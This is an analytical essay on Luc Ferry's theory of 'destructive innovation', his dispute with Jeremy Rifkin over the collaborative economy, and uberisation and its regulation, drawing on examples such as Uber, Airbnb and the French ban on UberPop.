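# Luc Ferry on uberisation, the collaborative economy and AI's effect on work

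## Destructive innovation: Ferry's reading of Schumpeter

Luc Ferry (born 1951) is a French philosopher who was minister of youth, national education and research under President Jacques Chirac from 2002 to 2004. He taught at universities in Lyon and Caen, and in 1985 he and Alain Renaut published *La Pensée 68*, a critique of anti-humanism in French thought. Ferry calls himself a republican of the right and a liberal, which in France means a supporter of free markets, but he adds that people who defend a system should be the first to notice its bad effects.

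In *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016), Ferry wrote about two changes he expected to upset ordinary life: medicine that enhances human beings, and the spread of platforms, companies such as Uber, Airbnb and BlaBlaCar whose software matches people who offer a good or service with people who want it. The third chapter covers the platforms and the fear that machines will end work. Ferry argues there that platforms extend capitalism, that automation destroys jobs but also continues to create others, and that the state should regulate the platforms rather than ban them or leave them alone. His reasoning comes from *L'Innovation destructrice* (2014), which he says in the introduction he is continuing. In that earlier book, he took over the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory of creative destruction and reversed its name to "destructive innovation".

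### Schumpeter's theory

Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian who ended his career at Harvard, set out the idea in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Economists of his time mostly thought of competition as many firms making the same thing in the same way and pushing the price down towards cost. Schumpeter thought this left out the competition that decides whether a firm survives, which comes from new products, new methods of production and new kinds of organisation. In his example, a second shop of the same type takes some of a small shopkeeper's customers, but department stores, chain stores and mail-order houses can put small shopkeepers out of business altogether. On this view, capitalism keeps renewing itself from within as new products, methods and organisations replace older ones.

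Profit drives the process. The first firm to sell a new product can charge well above cost for a while because it has no competitors. Imitators then reduce this profit, and eventually another innovation eliminates it. To keep making a profit, the firm must innovate again, and its workers and suppliers depend on its success. The same innovations therefore cause both growth and ruin, so a country that prevented all the ruin would also prevent most of the growth.

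### Ferry's argument

Ferry accepts this mechanism. He speaks of "destructive innovation" to stress what innovation destroys, beginning with jobs and extending to traditions and values.

Ferry starts from the idea that competition forces companies to innovate. In a 2007 lecture, *Construire des ponts vers l'à-venir*, he gave the example of a mobile phone maker whose next model, due out in three months, must beat the one already in people's pockets or the company will go under. In such an economy, he said, not to progress is to die. Ferry acknowledges that consumers gain. According to a review of the 2014 book in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, he keeps reminding readers how much better they live than people did fifty years earlier, asking who would want to sit in a Renault 4CV today, and has no patience with armchair anticapitalism.

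The same pressure makes machines, trades and skills obsolete. Ferry thinks it also wears away inherited authority. He writes that Europe has lived through an unprecedented dismantling of traditional values since modern capitalism began. He has in mind the rules of painting, tonality in music and the conventions of the theatre, as well as settled ideas about family and morals.

Ferry sees this as a blind process, made up of millions of competitive moves that nobody steers. In the 2007 lecture he teased critics of globalisation who imagine that a few powerful families control the financial markets. If they were right, he said, it would be good news, since someone would at least be in charge. Because he thinks nobody is, he worries about what he calls democratic dispossession, the loss of control that democracies suffer when markets are global and politics stays national.

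For Ferry, this absence of direction separates present-day innovation from progress as the Enlightenment understood it. He drew the contrast ten years before the 2014 book, in *Le syndrome du gyroscope* (2004), a note for the think tank Institut Montaigne. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, he writes, the best minds of Europe hoped that science would one day let people foresee and escape such disasters. They wanted to master nature as a means to freedom and happiness. Ferry then borrows from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that in a world of technique, mastery becomes its own purpose. A modern economy has to "progress" just as a gyroscope has to spin to stay upright, and there is no guarantee that it is heading anywhere good.

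The history of the word "innovation" gives Ferry some support. Artige (2022) notes in the reference entry *Innovation* that the term long had a bad name in politics and religion, and took on a positive sense only with the Enlightenment's faith in human improvement. But Ferry's comparison is lopsided, because he sets what philosophers hoped for in the eighteenth century against what firms do in the twenty-first. The spinning jenny dates from 1764, when Diderot was still publishing the *Encyclopédie*, and the cotton manufacturers who adopted it wanted cheaper yarn, much as a phone maker wants a better phone. And many researchers today still work towards cures for diseases. The change may instead be in public confidence that private competition and the general good go together, which is a weaker claim than Ferry's but easier to believe.

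### Who bears the losses

The standard answer to complaints about lost jobs is that new ones follow. Rightsdesk's *L'innovation destructrice*, a summary by the literary agent selling the 2014 book abroad, gives the example of Gutenberg, who put copyists out of work but made possible millions of jobs in printing. Ferry agrees that new jobs come, but denies that they console the copyist, because they go to other people, in other places, with other skills. Economists friendly to innovation concede this. In *Will Capitalism Save the World*, Guellec (2023) points out that even when total employment holds steady, the new jobs require different skills and are in different places from the old ones, so people who lose their jobs do not find others at once.

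The owner of an obsolete machine can write it off and may hold shares in the company that makes its successor, but a worker whose skill becomes obsolete usually has no other trade and cannot spread the risk. Manso (2026) argues in *La destrucción creativa y el capital humano* that the rules change for individuals when innovation destroys knowledge instead of machines.

Ferry's historical cases come from textiles. In 1811 English cloth-croppers and knitters, the Luddites, began entering workshops at night to smash the machines. In 1831 the silk weavers of Lyon, known as canuts, revolted and seized their city. Both groups were defending their autonomy, and a writer in La Vie des idées (2010) warns against treating them as mere opponents of the future. The writer notes that historians long dismissed artisans as bound by routine and unable to innovate, but that recent research has restored their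 part in the history of technology.

The English case suits Ferry better than the French one. A history text published by Prohistoire presents machine-breaking as the Luddites' only means of protest against employers who used new equipment to cut wages and hire children, but adds that the canuts did not systematically break looms. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of activists hostile to industrial technology, the canuts demanded a fixed minimum price for their work, the *tarif*, in November 1831, in the middle of a slump. The government sent 20,000 soldiers to retake the weavers' district and annulled the *tarif* on 7 December. The Lyon case is therefore good evidence that people harmed by economic change will not wait quietly for the benefits, but poor evidence about machines, since the quarrel was over pay.

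The promised new jobs may also come so late that a craftsman who loses his trade does not live to see them. Following the French economist Nicolas Bouzou, Ferry says that the drawbacks of general-purpose technologies (those that nearly every industry can use, such as steam power, electricity or computing) appear first and the benefits decades later. The economic historian Paul David described this delay with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their large productivity gains only in the 1920s. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the gains came once they had rebuilt their plants around many small motors.

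A contributor to Agrobiosciences draws on Kant for one reason earlier generations may have put up with this: the idea of progress consoles people by giving meaning to the sacrifices it demands, as long as the promised future seems both attractive and credible. This connects Ferry's two complaints. If innovation has no aim beyond survival, displaced workers lose their jobs and also the belief that would have given the loss meaning.

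### Does the inversion add anything?

"Destructive innovation" adds very little as a description of the economy. Schumpeter's noun was already "destruction", and he meant it. The reversed phrase does not reliably convey Ferry's emphasis either, since the agent on Rightsdesk tells foreign publishers that Ferry prefers it as the "more optimistic term". It also exaggerates if taken as a general law. *Innovation et destruction créatrice* (2021), from the business think tank Institut de l'Entreprise, observes that many new activities grow up beside the old ones or extend them. A first treatment for an untreatable disease, for example, puts hardly anyone out of work.

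Ferry's better claim to originality would be extending the argument from jobs to values, but others, including Schumpeter, had done this before him. Later chapters of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* describe how capitalism undermines the institutions that protect it, as the habit of rational calculation spreads from business to the rest of life and people begin to question property, authority and the bourgeois family. *Innovation, for what effect* (Heck, 2022) recalls the economic historian Karl Polanyi's view that innovation leads to social disintegration. In the 2007 lecture, Ferry himself credited Marx with the insight that capital is permanent revolution.

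Ferry's own account of morals raises a further difficulty, because he thinks new values replaced the old ones. In the lecture he argued that wage labour drew young people away from their villages and the supervision of the priest, that they then began to marry for love, and that love marriage led to a new devotion to children and to human beings in general. The reviewer in Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes a similar passage from the 2014 book, in which Ferry says that the sacred now has the face of humanity. If so, capitalism destroyed one set of values and helped to create another that Ferry prefers. Schumpeter's original wording fits that account better than Ferry's inversion of it does. Ferry's complaint about missing aims remains distinctive, but he had taken it from Heidegger in 2004.

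The most ambitious part of the theory links market competition to modern art. Ferry gives three reasons for the link in the 2007 lecture. First, the head of a company, like Picasso or Duchamp, must keep breaking with the past and innovating. Second, the people who buy avant-garde paintings are captains of industry, not workers. Third, businesses need people to shed their cultural and spiritual values, because someone with a rich inner life buys fewer useless things. Ferry illustrates the third reason with a businessman who deplores his grandchildren's manners and spelling, though he, as a seller to the young, is chiefly responsible for both.

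This is a loose argument. A likeness between two people does not show that one caused the other's behaviour. Rich buyers help to explain how avant-garde artists made a living, but do little to explain why they abandoned perspective or tonality. The dates do not fit the point about consumption, because Picasso and Schoenberg broke with the old rules before the First World War, decades before France had a mass consumer market. An effect can also suit business without business having caused it.

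Other writers have explained the avant-garde more specifically. Time's *A Farewell to the Future That Was* traced it to the rise of the European bourgeoisie and to the nineteenth-century salon, where visitors compared rival styles and judged for themselves, as churchgoers looking at an altarpiece had rarely done. That would be a form of competition, which Ferry could use in his argument. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in lectures on Manet that a reviewer discussed in La Vie des idées (2014), treated the autonomy of art as something artists won over time, and Manet as a painter who created a new position by challenging the academy's monopoly over legitimate art. On his account, the break came from the art world's own history, and the general pressure on firms to innovate explains little of it.

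The reviewer in Le Quotidien du Médecin found Ferry's analyses very interesting and his conclusions sometimes a little superficial, sometimes more considered. That seems fair, since Ferry is persuasive about what it is like to be on the losing side but much less so when he attributes both factory closures and atonal music to a single cause.

### Aghion on what tips the balance

Ferry has little to offer on when innovation creates more than it destroys. The French economist Philippe Aghion has spent more than three decades on that question, and in 2025 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Peter Howitt and the historian Joel Mokyr. Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992) puts Schumpeter's story into equations. In a simplified version, an innovation that earns a yearly profit π is worth

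V = π / (r + λ)

where r is the interest rate and λ the chance per year that a rival's innovation replaces it. Suppose the profit is €10 million and the interest rate 5%. With no rival ever in prospect the innovation is worth €200 million, and with a 20% yearly chance of replacement it is worth €40 million. The prospect of being destroyed thus reduces the reward for creating.

The model also makes precise the worry that a market might innovate badly. Innovators ignore the help their work gives to later inventors, which leads to too little innovation. They also ignore the loss they inflict on the firm they displace, which can lead to too much, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

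The balance then depends largely on institutions. Innovators need some protection for their ideas, and newcomers need a way into the market. In *The Power of Creative Destruction*, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel want the state to manage the social disruption and to stop successful innovators from blocking new ones. Guellec explains that they distinguish between what a firm earns from a new product and what it gains by lobbying against competitors, and would tax only the second heavily. He doubts that anyone can separate the two in practice, and gives the example of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, an outstanding innovator who also enjoys a huge monopoly rent.

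For displaced workers, Aghion and his co-authors favour Danish "flexicurity", under which employers can dismiss people easily and the state supports them while they look for other work. This partly answers Ferry's complaint, because it protects workers rather than their jobs. Guellec thinks it works for people between jobs, but he sees no proven remedy for places such as northern France or Baltimore, where an entire regional economy collapsed and the expected creation did not follow.

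Aghion and his colleagues disagree with Ferry most sharply about whether innovation can be steered. They think a carbon tax and subsidies for green research can make clean technology more profitable to develop than dirty technology, so that the same competitive pressure pushes firms towards an aim voters have chosen. If they are right, innovation is less blind than Ferry believes. He would have to reply that few governments are strong enough to do this alone, since firms and capital can leave. He said something close to this in the 2007 lecture, where he argued that a society hoping to regain some control over events must act on a larger scale than the nation state, which for France means Europe.

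## The collaborative economy: the end of capitalism or more of it?

Ferry applies his theory of innovation to platforms by arguing against Jeremy Rifkin, an American social theorist who has advised the European Union. Rifkin thinks new technology will push capitalism to the margins of economic life. In his own summary of *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016), Ferry calls Rifkin an "idéologue" and suggests that the world is heading instead towards a venal and deregulated "hyperliberalism".

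The two men disagree about the collaborative economy, meaning exchange between private individuals arranged through online platforms. Thomé reports in *As mudanças da terceira revolução industrial* that Ferry told an audience in São Paulo in 2019 that this economy is full of conflict rather than collaborative.

### Rifkin's argument

Rifkin made his case in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, excluding fixed costs. A publisher's fixed costs include what it pays the author and the editor before selling any copies. Its marginal cost is the paper, printing and delivery of one more copy, which falls to almost nothing for an e-book.

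Rifkin argues that firms competing for customers must cut their prices, so they invest in technology that raises productivity and lowers marginal cost. He writes that economists have always welcomed this but never expected marginal cost to come close to zero, as it already has in music, news and publishing. In an excerpt from the book, *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* (2014), he estimates that more than 40% of humanity makes its own videos, music, news or knowledge on fairly cheap devices and shares them at almost no cost.

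Rifkin's boldest step is to extend the argument from information to physical goods. He expects the communications internet to merge with an "energy internet", on which households trade the electricity they generate, and a "logistics internet" for moving goods. Sensors would connect machines, vehicles, homes and warehouses in the Internet of Things. Anyone could use the resulting data to produce and deliver things more efficiently, until the marginal cost of many physical goods also fell close to zero. As early signs, Rifkin cites the millions of people who generate their own green power, some 100,000 hobbyists with 3D printers, and six million students on free online courses.

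Rivals can undercut a firm that charges far more than its marginal cost, so as marginal cost approaches zero, price and profit should too. Prospect's *The zero marginal cost society* compares this with Marx, in that capitalism undermines itself, but through its own success rather than a workers' revolt.

Someone must still organise production when it earns little profit. Rifkin's answer is the commons, his name for activities that people manage together outside both the market and the state, as in charities, cooperatives and sports clubs. He cites a survey of 40 countries that estimated these organisations' yearly spending at $2.2 trillion. On a worldwide "collaborative commons", people would share cars, homes, clothes and tools, and access would matter more than ownership. Rifkin writes that such an economy depends more on social trust than on anonymous market forces.

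He expects the commons to be the main organiser of economic life in most of the world by 2050. Capitalism would survive as "a powerful niche player", mainly by bundling network services. He told El Temps, in *El començament d'una revolució* (2014), that cooperatives would gradually displace companies by 2050.

Most economists would object that nobody innovates without a chance of recovering the up-front cost. Rifkin replies that millions of people already create software, courses and designs under open-source licences, and he considers the results at least equal to the great bursts of innovation under twentieth-century capitalism.

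### Ferry's reply

Ferry accepts that marginal costs fall but denies that profits must fall with them. In the third chapter of *La Révolution transhumaniste*, he argues that profit would vanish only if everyone could produce at zero marginal cost, and that the big platforms prevent this. They are larger than any newcomer and offer a wider range. They also keep innovating, patent the results and own brands that customers recognise.

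His example is a song on iTunes, Apple's online music store. Suppose that 1,000 sales repay the investment. The 1,001st sale then costs nothing, and everything it brings in is profit. For a price p, a marginal cost c, a number of sales q and an up-front cost F,

profit = (p − c) × q − F

Suppose a song costs €1,000 to put on sale and sells for €1, with a marginal cost of zero. The seller breaks even after 1,000 sales and has made a profit of €99,000 after 100,000. When there is only one seller, zero marginal cost increases profit.

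Now suppose ten shops each spend €1,000 to offer the same recording. At a price of €1, any of them could take the whole market by charging 90 cents. Another would then charge 80 cents, and because an extra copy costs nothing, undercutting is profitable at any price above zero. The price falls to near zero and each shop loses its €1,000. This is the outcome Rifkin predicts. But a shop that expects a price war will not spend the €1,000, so one or a few sellers will end up with the market unless somebody supplies the song out of enthusiasm or with public money.

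Size protects those sellers further. A shop with 100,000 buyers can recover its €1,000 by charging each one cent, while a shop with 1,000 buyers must charge each a euro. The left-wing French economist Matthieu Montalban likewise argues in *L'économie collaborative et la robotique* (2016) that high fixed costs and near-zero marginal costs allow young companies to grow very fast and become monopolies, especially because an app becomes more useful to each user as others join.

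Ferry contrasts iTunes with the small local shop, which has to pay for premises and can stock only a limited number of discs. According to Parra Ferreras's review, *La Revolución Transhumanista* (2021), something that starts out almost free can enrich some people and ruin others, which is another example of destructive innovation.

Apple's marginal cost on iTunes was well above zero, because it paid the record company about 70 cents for each 99-cent song. Its executives used to say that the store did little better than break even, and Apple made its money on the iPod. Ferry's conclusion still holds, since Apple used songs, which cost little to copy, to sell a device that cost much more to reproduce.

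### How free services make money

Ferry uses two ideas from other writers to explain why a service that charges nothing usually remains part of the market, even if it may seem to have left it as Rifkin predicts.

Ferry takes the "long tail" from Chris Anderson, who introduced it in 2004 as editor of the technology magazine Wired. A record shop has limited shelf space and must fill it with hits, but an online shop can list everything because storing one more title costs almost nothing. If 900,000 obscure songs each sell two copies a year, that makes 1.8 million sales that no physical shop could have afforded to pursue. Anderson also applied the idea to advertising, where Google can sell advertisements to millions of small businesses that would never have bought a page in a newspaper.

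The long tail helps explain why a wide range of products protects a platform, but Anderson overstated how far sales would shift away from hits. In 2008, Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School found that the top 10% of titles on the online music service Rhapsody accounted for 78% of plays.

The theory of two-sided markets offers a fuller explanation. Jean Tirole, the French economist who won the Nobel prize in 2014, developed it with Jean-Charles Rochet in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003). A two-sided platform serves two groups that need each other, such as readers and advertisers. It has to decide how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between them. Platforms often profit by charging nothing to the group that attracts the other.

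Suppose a search engine has 10 million users and advertisers pay it €20 a year to reach each one, for a total of €200 million. If it charges users €5 a year and 6 million of them leave, it earns €25 for each of the remaining 4 million, or €100 million. Giving the service away doubles its revenue, so charging nothing is a way of making profit and doesn't show that profit has disappeared. SFdS's *L'économie du gratuit* (2016), the record of a debate at the French statistical society, similarly argues that free digital services depend on the value users create for one another by joining, although the public attributes them to cheaper technology.

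Users give companies such as Google and Facebook their attention and personal information instead of money. Ferry describes this as a trade in personal data. Data brokers do collect and sell files on individuals, but Google and Facebook mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach a chosen type of person. In 2015 Facebook took in $17.9 billion, nearly all from advertising, or about $12 per monthly user.

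Even Ferry's example of access without ownership worked this way. He asks why anyone in Paris should own a bicycle when the hire scheme Vélib' leaves them freer. When he wrote, the outdoor advertising company JCDecaux ran Vélib' in return for the use of the city's billboards.

### Putting a price on favours

Uber, Airbnb and BlaBlaCar, which sells seats in private cars on long journeys, make most of their money from commissions. To explain them, Ferry draws on the economist Charles-Antoine Schwerer, who argues that platforms turn favours into paid services. People used to pick up hitchhikers or let a friend of a friend sleep in the spare room. Now the lift and the room have a price, and a company takes a share. In the introduction to *La revolución transhumanista*, Alianza Editorial's Spanish edition of his book, Ferry says that the new apps "commodify" cars, homes, clothes and services that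 were not on the market before, and he calls the outcome hypercapitalist.

Couchsurfing supports Ferry's argument. It began in 2004 as a non-profit website through which travellers stayed with strangers for free, became a commercial company in 2011 and started charging its members in 2020. BlaBlaCar fits his argument less well. It caps prices so that drivers share the cost of the trip without making a profit, and many of its passengers would otherwise have bought a train ticket, so their paid rides did not replace favours.

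Left-wing critics reach Ferry's diagnosis from Marx instead of Schumpeter. Montalban points out that renting out a flat is simply a profitable use of private property, however the website presents it. This weakens Rifkin's argument, because he counts rentals among the ways people share things on the commons. *La révolution de Jeremy Rifkin, ou la fin capitaliste du capitalisme*, a review of Rifkin in Contretemps, likewise criticises the term "collaborative economy" for lumping capitalist businesses together with activities meant to be socially useful.

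Observers friendlier to business agree on the facts. The journalist Adrian Wooldridge told Pawlowski in the interview *The new "industrial revolution"* that people had thought the sharing economy was a socialist enterprise, and that big, profit-seeking companies now drive similar ventures. Asked what had gone wrong, he answered, "Nothing." These camps disagree about the remedy. Montalban would like the state to buy or build platforms, whereas Ferry wants rules for private ones.

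Users' motives also count against Rifkin, since most people take a BlaBlaCar because it is cheap. Montalban cites a 2013 survey in which 77% of people saw the platforms mainly as a way to spend less or earn more, while only 36% mentioned social ties or the environment.

Ferry goes further and doubts that young people care more about others than their parents did. He cites a University of Michigan study of 14,000 students that found 40% less empathy than in earlier generations, but the study supports him less than this figure suggests. Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing published it in 2011, pooling 72 samples of American college students who had filled in the same questionnaire about themselves between 1979 and 2009. The 40% describes a fall in rank. For concern about others, the average student of 2009 would have stood at roughly the 26th percentile of the students of 1979 instead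 of the 50th, although the average score fell by only about half a point on a five-point scale.

A bigger problem is that the decline came before the platforms, since Airbnb started in 2008 and Uber in 2009. Konrath and other colleagues extended the data to 2018 in a 2023 update and found that both concern for others and the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view had risen since 2009. Ferry could not have known this in 2016. The rise does not prove Rifkin right, since nothing links it to sharing cars or homes, but the original study can no longer serve as evidence that a generation is growing colder.

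### The Wikipedia exception

Ferry grants Rifkin one real example, Wikipedia. Volunteers write it, readers pay nothing, and it carries no advertising. In the University of Montpellier's *Toward an "Uberization" of society?*, the economist Michel Garrabé likewise distinguishes a non-market economy such as Wikipedia's from companies like Uber and Airbnb that have shareholders and aim to maximise profit.

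Tom Slee, a critic of Silicon Valley with a long career in software, says in Democracia Socialista's *A economia do compartilhamento não bate com a realidade altamente comercial* that Wikipedia is the only non-commercial site in the world's top 50. That suggests it is a rare case. But Wikipedia took over most of the market for encyclopedias, which had been a profitable business for two centuries, for the reasons Rifkin gives: copies cost nothing and enough people will write without pay.

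Free software, which anyone may use and modify, is a second exception and arguably a larger one, since much of the internet runs on it. Its history shows how commons and companies can coexist. The sociologist Sébastien Broca writes that programmers created it in the 1980s in protest against proprietary code, yet Google, Amazon and Facebook now depend on it, so capitalism seems to have absorbed a fairly radical critique of itself. Rifkin is therefore right that people innovate without owning the result, but he underestimates how easily a company can build a profitable service on their free work.

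### Were the platforms profitable?

Neither Uber nor Airbnb was making an annual profit in 2016, when Ferry wrote of their extraordinary and rapid profits. Uber's accounts show an operating loss of $3.0 billion that year on revenue of $3.8 billion. Its operating losses from 2016 to 2022 totalled about $29 billion, though that period includes the pandemic and a large charge for employees' shares when the company went public in 2019. Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, followed by $2.8 billion in 2024 and more than $5 billion in 2025.

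Airbnb lost much less, $70 million in 2017 and $17 million in 2018, but it too took until 2022 to make its first annual net profit, of $1.9 billion. In 2024 it made $2.6 billion.

Ferry may have confused profit with market value, since investors already valued Uber at more than $60 billion at the end of 2015. They were betting on future profits, and the bet has now largely paid off. Ferry was therefore right about the direction of change, and Rifkin was wrong. But Ferry's word "rapid" was badly mistaken, and the reason matters for his theory.

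Providing one more taxi ride costs far more than providing one more digital copy of a song. The software that matches driver and passenger costs almost nothing to run again, but each extra ride needs a driver, a car and fuel. If Uber keeps a quarter of a €20 fare, it has €5 to cover insurance, card fees and support, and for years it also spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. Most of what people share through platforms likewise has a marginal cost well above zero, which weakens Rifkin's case.

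Ferry's description of Uber as a near-monopoly has a similar flaw. He mentions Heetch, a French start-up that undercut Uber's prices, which should be hard to do against a near-monopoly. Heetch could do it because passengers and drivers can keep several apps on the same phone, and because a large fleet in Paris is of no use to a passenger in Lyon, so a newcomer needs to win over only one city at a time. Uber gave up China to its local rival Didi in 2016 and South-East Asia to Grab in 2018. Airbnb is harder to compete with because its guests travel between cities, so a rival would need hosts nearly everywhere. Size and brand therefore protect some platforms much more than others, a difference missing from Ferry's general argument.

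### Rifkin's stronger ground

Rifkin's forecast is for 2050, and it always included capitalist companies that bundle network services, which fairly describes Airbnb. The success of such companies therefore does not refute him on its own. He also stood by his view in an interview that IHU (2016), an institute at a Brazilian university, published two years after the book. He called the collaborative economy a new economic system, like capitalism and socialism before it, and said it was here to stay.

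His early signs have turned out differently. Online courses support Ferry's view. Harvard and MIT founded edX, one of the largest providers, as a non-profit and sold it to a for-profit company, 2U, for $800 million in 2021.

Electricity is Rifkin's strongest example. Sunlight and wind cost nothing, so once a solar or wind farm is built, another unit of power is almost free. Wholesale prices follow the marginal cost of the last power station needed to meet demand, and they collapse on sunny or windy days. In Germany they were below zero for 457 hours in 2024. Households benefit little because their bills also pay for cables, reserve capacity and taxes, which are mostly fixed costs.

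The collapse in prices also raises the problem of the ten shops again. An investor who expects free electricity at noon has little reason to build the next solar park. Rifkin would have cooperatives invest instead, and many in Germany have done so. But most large projects in Europe rely on a long-term contract with a corporate customer or on a price that the government guarantees.

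## Uberisation: bypassing the professionals, and how to regulate it

Ferry disagreed with Rifkin about who profits from platforms. He calls what platforms do to existing trades "uberisation", which he defines fairly narrowly as competition against an established profession, often by private individuals who offer something they own, such as a car or a flat, on the market.

Ferry distinguishes uberisation from digitisation, in which computers do tasks that people did before. Letting a flat on Airbnb involves software but doesn't automate the work, since a person still has to hand over the keys and wash the sheets. An office that sorts its address file by computer automates a clerk's task without bringing outsiders into anyone's trade.

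Ferry is thinking mainly of taxi drivers and hoteliers. Both earn their living largely from an asset that millions of private individuals also own and leave idle much of the time. Surgeons are safer from this kind of competition because hardly anyone else has surgical skills.

### Harder cases

Uber's original service for private drivers put amateurs in competition with taxi drivers, and its software took over the work of the dispatcher who used to answer the telephone and send out a cab.

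The definition fits less well once the driver has a licence. French private-hire drivers, known as VTC drivers, must qualify and register, and passengers must book them in advance. Contretemps' *« Sharing Economy », la révolution de la servitude*, a left-wing critique, says only a third of Uber's 15,000 drivers in France worked for themselves and the rest drove for VTC companies. These drivers are professionals competing with other professionals, so Uber itself is no longer a clear case of uberisation in France.

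Food delivery fits even less well. The courier's bicycle is a private asset, but there was hardly an established profession of restaurant couriers for the platforms to undercut. Deliveroo and its rivals bypassed the employment contract instead. A pizzeria would once have employed its delivery rider, whereas a platform pays a self-employed rider for each trip.

Amazon's effect on bookshops is mostly ordinary competition. Campus, the magazine of the University of Geneva, includes Amazon in a dossier on uberisation, alongside Uber and Airbnb. But Amazon sells new books from its own warehouses with its own employees, much as the mail-order houses in Schumpeter's example did. Only its marketplace, where private individuals can sell second-hand copies, meets Ferry's definition.

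Ferry's definition is narrow enough to classify these examples, but it treats food couriers as a marginal case, and the legal status of couriers and drivers later became the main dispute about platforms.

### Why a book on transhumanism covers platforms

Ferry links platforms to the enhancement of human beings through technology, through a shared wish to turn fate into choice, and through politics.

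In *Penser le XXIe siècle*, Ferry dates a third industrial revolution from the invention of the Web in 1990 and counts eight innovations in it, including nanotechnology, robotics, 3D printing and stem-cell research. He presents transhumanism and the collaborative economy as its two main results. In the extract published by Alianza Editorial, he expects such technologies to change medicine and the economy more in forty years than in the previous four thousand. The link between some of these innovations and the collaborative economy is weak, because Airbnb and Uber needed websites, smartphones and card payments, but not stem-cell research.

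Ferry also links platforms to transhumanism. Transhumanists want people to choose traits that are now determined by chance, and Ferry thinks platforms free people from intermediaries in a similar way, because a traveller no longer has to go through a hotel or a taxi firm. But licensing rules, unlike genetic inheritance, are laws that a parliament can repeal. Platforms are also intermediaries themselves, since a driver who leaves a taxi firm for Uber still has a company choosing his passengers and setting his fares.

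Platforms can even reinforce inequalities of birth, because people need to have a flat before they can let it. According to Contretemps, 86% of Airbnb's listings in Paris were entire homes. Someone who has inherited a second flat near the Louvre can gain far more from Airbnb than someone who rents a room in the suburbs.

The third link is a liberal hostility to inherited constraints. *L'éternité et après*, Le Quotidien du Médecin's review of the book, traces it to the heirs of David Hume, John Stuart Mill and William James, who supposedly think people should do whatever they can do and the state should stay out of it. This is unfair to Mill, who usually favoured leaving trade free but wrote in *On Liberty* that it is a social act and so falls within society's jurisdiction.

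The comparison between medicine and the economy works best as a description of the choice governments face. In both fields, they must decide whether to forbid, permit or regulate something that many people want and that may harm others. In his summary of the book, Ferry says he wants to rehabilitate regulation as a philosophical ideal, and he calls it vital in both fields.

### Neither a ban nor laissez-faire

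Ferry's test case is UberPop, a cheap service Uber launched in Paris in 2014, in which private drivers without a licence carried paying passengers. He called the French ban on it futile, but he also thought laissez-faire was untenable. He asked instead for a proper social status for independent workers and for taxes that let the services survive.

Both sides of the UberPop dispute had a case. Taxi drivers had gone into debt to buy licences that cost up to €200,000, as Contretemps notes, and unlicensed competitors threatened to make that investment worthless. The private drivers were earning useful extra money, and students could afford the fares. A ban sacrifices the private drivers and their passengers, while laissez-faire sacrifices the taxi drivers. The economist Giovanni Ferro-Luzzi, interviewed in Campus, also thought that banning Uber would not work and wanted minimum safeguards.

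Drivers' earnings strengthen the case against laissez-faire. Contretemps describes a hypothetical driver who works 40 hours a week and takes €3,680 a month in fares. Uber's 25% commission costs him €920, social contributions €200, the telephone and other expenses €200, and the car €1,800. He keeps €560. If the car cost €1,000 a month, he would keep €1,360. Either way, he bears all the risk of a bad month. When the Belgian delivery company Take Eat Easy collapsed in July 2016, 2,500 couriers lost their work overnight and had no right to unemployment benefit.

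French law puts workers into two main groups. Employees have a minimum wage, paid leave and unemployment insurance, while the self-employed have much less protection but can work when and for whom they like. Ferry would improve the position of the self-employed, which makes sense for a driver who really runs his own business. But his proposal doesn't settle who counts as self-employed, and a company that controls its workers closely saves a lot of money by calling them independent.

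### Democratic dispossession

Ferry expected any regulation to be difficult because citizens and their politicians were losing control over events, a democratic dispossession he had been warning about since 2004. His note for the Institut Montaigne that year starts from the French Revolution's promise that citizens would make their own history. Now a board thousands of kilometres away can close a factory, and neither the workers nor the politicians they elected have any say. He writes that a leading politician has power over his appointees but very little over the course of the world.

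Ferry takes part of the explanation from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who thought the nation state had suited an earlier stage of modern life but was now too small to deal with the risks people face. The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl, for example, did not stop at the French border. Ferry already hoped for action on a European scale, though he admitted the state of Europe at the time gave little reason for optimism.

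The same note describes an internal weakness. Voters are nostalgic, afraid of the future and envious of their neighbours, so they demand real reforms provided they are no worse off themselves. Ferry concludes that the state can now only assist civil society, helping good developments along but no longer directing them. In her review of the 2016 book, Parra Ferreras also reports Ferry's complaint that European politicians know very little about technology.

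Platforms are a good test of this theory because they are only partly global. Uber can run its international business from Amsterdam, but the car, the driver and the passenger are in Paris, where the police can stop them. If the theory is right, a national government should find it hard to tax Uber but much easier to regulate its rides.

Ferry's pessimism about tax was largely justified. Airbnb paid less than €70,000 in French corporation tax for 2015, although France was one of its biggest markets. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on the French digital revenue of very large companies. This is the sort of tax Ferry had asked for, since it has not driven the platforms out, but the United States threatened tariffs on French goods in response.

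### What happened to UberPop

The ban on UberPop worked. The Thévenoud law of October 2014 made it a crime to organise paid rides with unlicensed drivers, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Uber kept the service running for nine months while it fought the law in court. On 25 June 2015 taxi drivers blocked roads around Paris, and some attacked Uber cars. Four days later the police took two Uber managers into custody, and on 3 July Uber suspended UberPop, which never returned. France's constitutional court upheld the ban that September, and in 2018 the European Court of Justice also ruled in France's favour.

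Ferry's book, which called the ban futile, therefore came out nine months after the ban had succeeded. He was right only in the looser sense that Uber stayed and grew with licensed drivers. In 2022 newspapers published the Uber Files, internal documents that a former lobbyist had leaked to the Guardian. They showed that Emmanuel Macron, as economy minister, had privately discussed easier licensing with Uber around the time of the suspension. In early 2016 the government cut the compulsory training for new VTC drivers from 250 hours to seven. France had banned amateur drivers and made it easier to become a professional, which is closer to Ferry's middle way than to prohibition, although Uber privately influenced the terms.

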